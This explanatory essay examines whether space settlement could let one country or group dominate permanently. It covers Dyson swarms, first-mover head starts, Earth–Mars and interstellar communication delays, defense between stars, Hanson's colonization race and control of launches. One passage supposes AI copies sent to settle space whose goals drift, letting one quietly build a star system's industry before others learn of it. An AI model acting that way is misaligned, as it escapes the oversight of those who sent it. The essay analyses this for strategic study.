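By the time sunlight reaches Earth's orbit, it has spread over a sphere with a radius of about 150 million kilometers. Earth catches only the light that falls on a disk with a radius (R) of 6,371 kilometers. If d is the distance to the Sun, Earth's share is the area of the disk divided by the area of the sphere:

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's light. In his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson argues that a country that dominated the solar system would therefore dominate economically. Solar collectors that caught 0.1 percent of the Sun's light would receive about 2.2 million times as much energy as the whole Earth does.

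A Dyson swarm is a large group of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Robots could mine asteroids to build collectors and use their power to mine more. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years to build, a range its author admits is subjective.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 guarantees all states free access to celestial bodies and forbids nations from appropriating them, according to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*. But American law lets companies keep what they mine from asteroids, and the forum essay notes that building a Dyson swarm is currently legal.

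Davidson is unsure how countries would divide these resources. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the resources, since its rivals would be launching machines too and would know they had to stop it from taking everything. Or it might get more than 90 percent, if going first brings a large enough advantage.

Suppose the space industries of the leader and its rivals double at the same rate until nothing is left to claim, and neither side can seize what the other has. If the leader begins with 60 percent of the combined industry and both sides start expanding at the same time, it ends with 60 percent. To end with 90 percent, it needs a head start of about 2.6 doublings. That is 31 months if the industries double every year, but less than three months if they double every month.

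The forum essay gives other reasons to expect a first-mover advantage. In its example, someone invests $500 million in a swarm that grows 80-fold in four years, so a rival starting then would need $40 billion to catch up. Collectors closer to the Sun could also shade those farther out. A collector at half the distance needs only a quarter of the area to catch the same amount of light.

One commenter replied that no power with the technology would wait even a year to start, because the disadvantage of waiting would be obvious. Davidson suggested in another comment that economies may have so much room to grow on Earth that a leader could gain a decisive advantage before anyone needed to expand into space.

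Even if each country claimed space only in proportion to its economic output, space settlement could make a temporary lead permanent. If the leader claims 90 percent of the solar system while it has 90 percent of world output, the follower can later match its technology but not its energy and raw materials. This argument gives stronger support to the claim that a leader could keep its lead than to the claim that a country could gain one.

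Natural resources made up 3 percent of the wealth of rich countries in 2014, compared with about half in poor ones, according to figures quoted in McCluskey's *Book review* (2023). Skilled workers are scarce today, but if machines could build more machines, energy and materials might become the main limits on growth.

### What Earth could still control

The distance between Earth and Mars varies from 54.6 million to 401 million kilometers, according to The Space Review. Light travels about 300,000 kilometers a second, so a signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to travel between them. The nearest star after the Sun is 4.2 light-years away.

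| Place | One-way delay | Wait for a reply | What a government on Earth could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | Steer machines directly |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes | Approve plans and give daily orders |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | Set goals before departure and send advice |

The communication delay between Earth and Mars is short by historical standards. Letters from London took weeks to reach Boston, yet Britain governed its American colonies for more than 150 years. Sending troops would be harder. The trip takes more than six months with today's rockets, and the planets line up for the trip only about every 26 months, so rebels might have almost three years before any troops arrived. A government on Earth would need loyal forces already on Mars, possibly AI enforcers.

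At the nearest star, even that might not be enough. News of a rebellion would take 4.2 years to reach Earth, and ships traveling at a tenth of the speed of light would need another 42 years to reach the colony. If the colony's industry doubled every five years, it would be about 640 times as large by the time the ships arrived.

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Robin Hanson suggests that a world government might ban interstellar settlement because independent colonies could undo its rules on population, competition and the values of future generations, and could not take part in its decisions as equals without slowing everything down. But a single group that escaped and kept expanding could defeat the ban. If a thousand outposts each had a 0.1 percent chance per century of producing such a group, the chance of none escaping would be 37 percent after one century and under 1 percent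 after five.

### Colonies, conflict and copies

Deudney wants states on Earth to restrain each other through arms control, and he thinks large-scale space settlement would make this much harder. *Brightening the Skies* (Crawford 2022) summarizes the case Deudney made in his 2020 book *Dark Skies*. Powers might fight over resources in space, and colonies might fight each other or Earth. Settlers could divert asteroids to use as weapons, and their descendants might evolve into species with little in common with humans. Deudney concludes that people should not settle space even if they become able to.

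A colony that could send an asteroid toward Earth could deter an invasion much as a nuclear state can. The strength of this deterrent depends on how early Earth could detect the attack. In a reply to the LessWrong post *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation*, one commenter argues that defenders would see an approaching attack days or even months ahead, which would remove the advantage of striking first.

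McCluskey thinks Deudney exaggerates the danger of war. By his count, Britain spent only about 11 years out of four centuries at war with the places it had settled in North America, Australia and elsewhere. This is some evidence that distant colonies can be peaceful, but it gives a would-be singleton little reason to expect to remain dominant over them. The United States became more powerful than Britain, and Canada and Australia became independent without a war.

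Colonies might also push Earth toward unity by posing a threat to it. In a passage McCluskey quotes, Deudney calls a threat from beyond "a sure path to the political unification of the Earth." Settlement could therefore concentrate power on Earth while leaving the solar system as a whole more divided.

Crawford replies to Deudney that people will have to build stronger common institutions anyway to survive on Earth, and could extend them into space. He favors a federation that handles only the problems its members can't solve locally. Such a federation might work between Earth and Mars, where a question and its answer take at most 45 minutes, but a single exchange of proposals between stars would take years.

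A government could settle space with AI systems instead of people. The systems could all be copies with the same fixed goals, which they would carry out without further orders. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, another forum essay, warns that whoever reaches space first could lock in its own values this way. Because Bostrom counts a world of shared values as a singleton, these copies might form one even if they rarely communicated.

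However, copies with the same goals would not always make the same decisions. Copies at two stars would learn different things and might disagree about how best to pursue their goal, and they would have no quick way to settle the dispute. A goal such as "protect your own colony" would even put identical copies in conflict. If one copy's goals changed, it could build up the industry of an entire star system before the others found out.

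### Attack and defense between stars

A center that could easily destroy disobedient colonies might rule them despite the delay. But the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that distance usually protects the defender. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours illustrates the argument with two equally advanced civilizations in neighboring galaxies, 2.5 million light-years apart.

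Lasers would arrive without warning, but the attacker would have to aim them using information that was 5 million years out of date by the time they hit. They could destroy planets, whose orbits are predictable, but would miss habitats that kept changing course. Projectiles could steer toward their targets, but they travel more slowly than light, so the defender might see them coming and deflect them. Invasion ships would have to slow down, which would make them visible for thousands of years, and then fight an enemy with all its industry nearby.

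Defenders would have much less warning of an attack from a neighboring star. A projectile launched from 4.2 light-years away at 90 percent of the speed of light would arrive less than six months after the light from its launch.

Lasers would also be more dangerous at that range. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, points out that Millidge underestimated how much a beam spreads. By its formula, infrared light from a mirror 1,000 kilometers wide would spread to a radius of about 29 million kilometers between the galaxies, but only about 50 kilometers between the Sun and the nearest star. The critique agrees that defense probably wins between galaxies, but calls the argument circular because it assumes two equal sides. A center with a thousand times a colony's industry might still defeat the colony.

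*3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that a star system with a developed Dyson swarm could hold off an attacker who spent five times as much. But it expects attackers to have the advantage until settlers have built a swarm, perhaps for the first 20 years after they arrive. A center that wanted to stop a colony from becoming independent would therefore have to act early, or send its forces along with the settlers.

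Strong defenses would protect whoever settled a place first. Wiblin notes that the settlement period could therefore largely determine who controls the universe's resources from then on. A single power that sent all the settlers might keep its control, but if a hundred groups sent them, conquest would be unlikely to unite those groups later.

### Hanson's colonization race

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlement that nobody controls. Colonies make their own decisions and vary in what they value, and each star goes to whoever arrives first. A colony builds up resources and then launches probes, some of which survive to found new colonies.

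Suppose stars are 10 light-years apart and probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light, so each trip takes 100 years, and one probe in 100 survives. A colony that waits 50 years can launch 100 probes and found one new colony on average, while a colony that waits 100 years can launch 10,000 probes and found 100. But each step takes 200 years with the longer wait and 150 with the shorter one, so after 100 steps the settlers who wait longer are 5,000 years behind and the stars ahead of them are already taken.

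Hanson concludes that the frontier will move at the highest speed at which each colony can still replace itself. If frontier colonies left more than one surviving successor on average, some descendants could give up the extra survivors to go faster, and they would become the new frontier. Settlers there would use nearly everything they found to keep moving. Any colony that held back resources to obey a distant government would fall behind.

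Bostrom lists preventing this race to settle space among the advantages of a singleton. Hanson (2008) writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that whether the race happens depends on how strongly people's descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If a singleton controlled all departures, it could send only settlers who would follow its rules.

Competition would also have less effect if probes could make longer jumps. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that the short jumps Hanson assumes allow many generations in which the fastest settlers can outcompete the others. Crossing 100,000 light-years takes 10,000 generations in jumps of 10 light-years but only ten in jumps of 10,000. With fewer generations, the original senders would have a better chance of determining what the later colonies were like.

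### Launches and the first factories

SpaceX carries most of the world's cargo to orbit. It launched 2,330 tonnes in 2025, 81 percent of the total, according to Kadoa's *SpaceX Launches More Mass to Orbit Than the Rest of the World* (2026). Its share was 67 percent in the second quarter of 2026, based on figures in BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026). Customers have few alternatives. Reuters (2026) reported that at least seven spacecraft companies had learned that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had no room until 2028 or 2029.

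Researchers quoted by the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge warn that governments depend on launch companies they cannot command, and recommend keeping other providers available. But the United States licenses SpaceX's launches and could close the company's launch sites. It has no such power over China, which made 26 of the world's 81 orbital launches in the second quarter, compared with 47 by American companies. Stopping China's launches by force would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state.

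A power that got ahead might try to block others from reaching space. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) considers a plan to send out self-sufficient machines and then fill low orbit with debris. The paper is mostly skeptical that this would work, because launch sites are hard to hide and easy to sabotage, rivals could launch their own machines before the debris became too thick, and better shielding might get rockets through. A power strong enough to overcome these obstacles could perhaps take over Earth directly.

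Control of launches would matter less once factories in space could copy themselves. If a 1,000-tonne set of machines doubled every year, it would grow to about a million tonnes in ten years. SpaceX would need more than 400 years to launch that much at its 2025 rate. No such machines exist in 2026. Who benefits from them could depend on how much the smallest workable set weighs. Perhaps only the leading launch power could afford to send a 10,000-tonne set, but many governments and companies could afford to send a 50-tonne one, and stopping them all would be very hard.

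Until a colony can make its own chips, medicines and spare parts, whoever controls its supplies from Earth can force it to obey. If one power already controls all launches when self-sufficient colonies become possible, it can choose the settlers and claim the resources for itself. If several powers can launch by then, each could found a colony that would survive even if a rival later conquered Earth.
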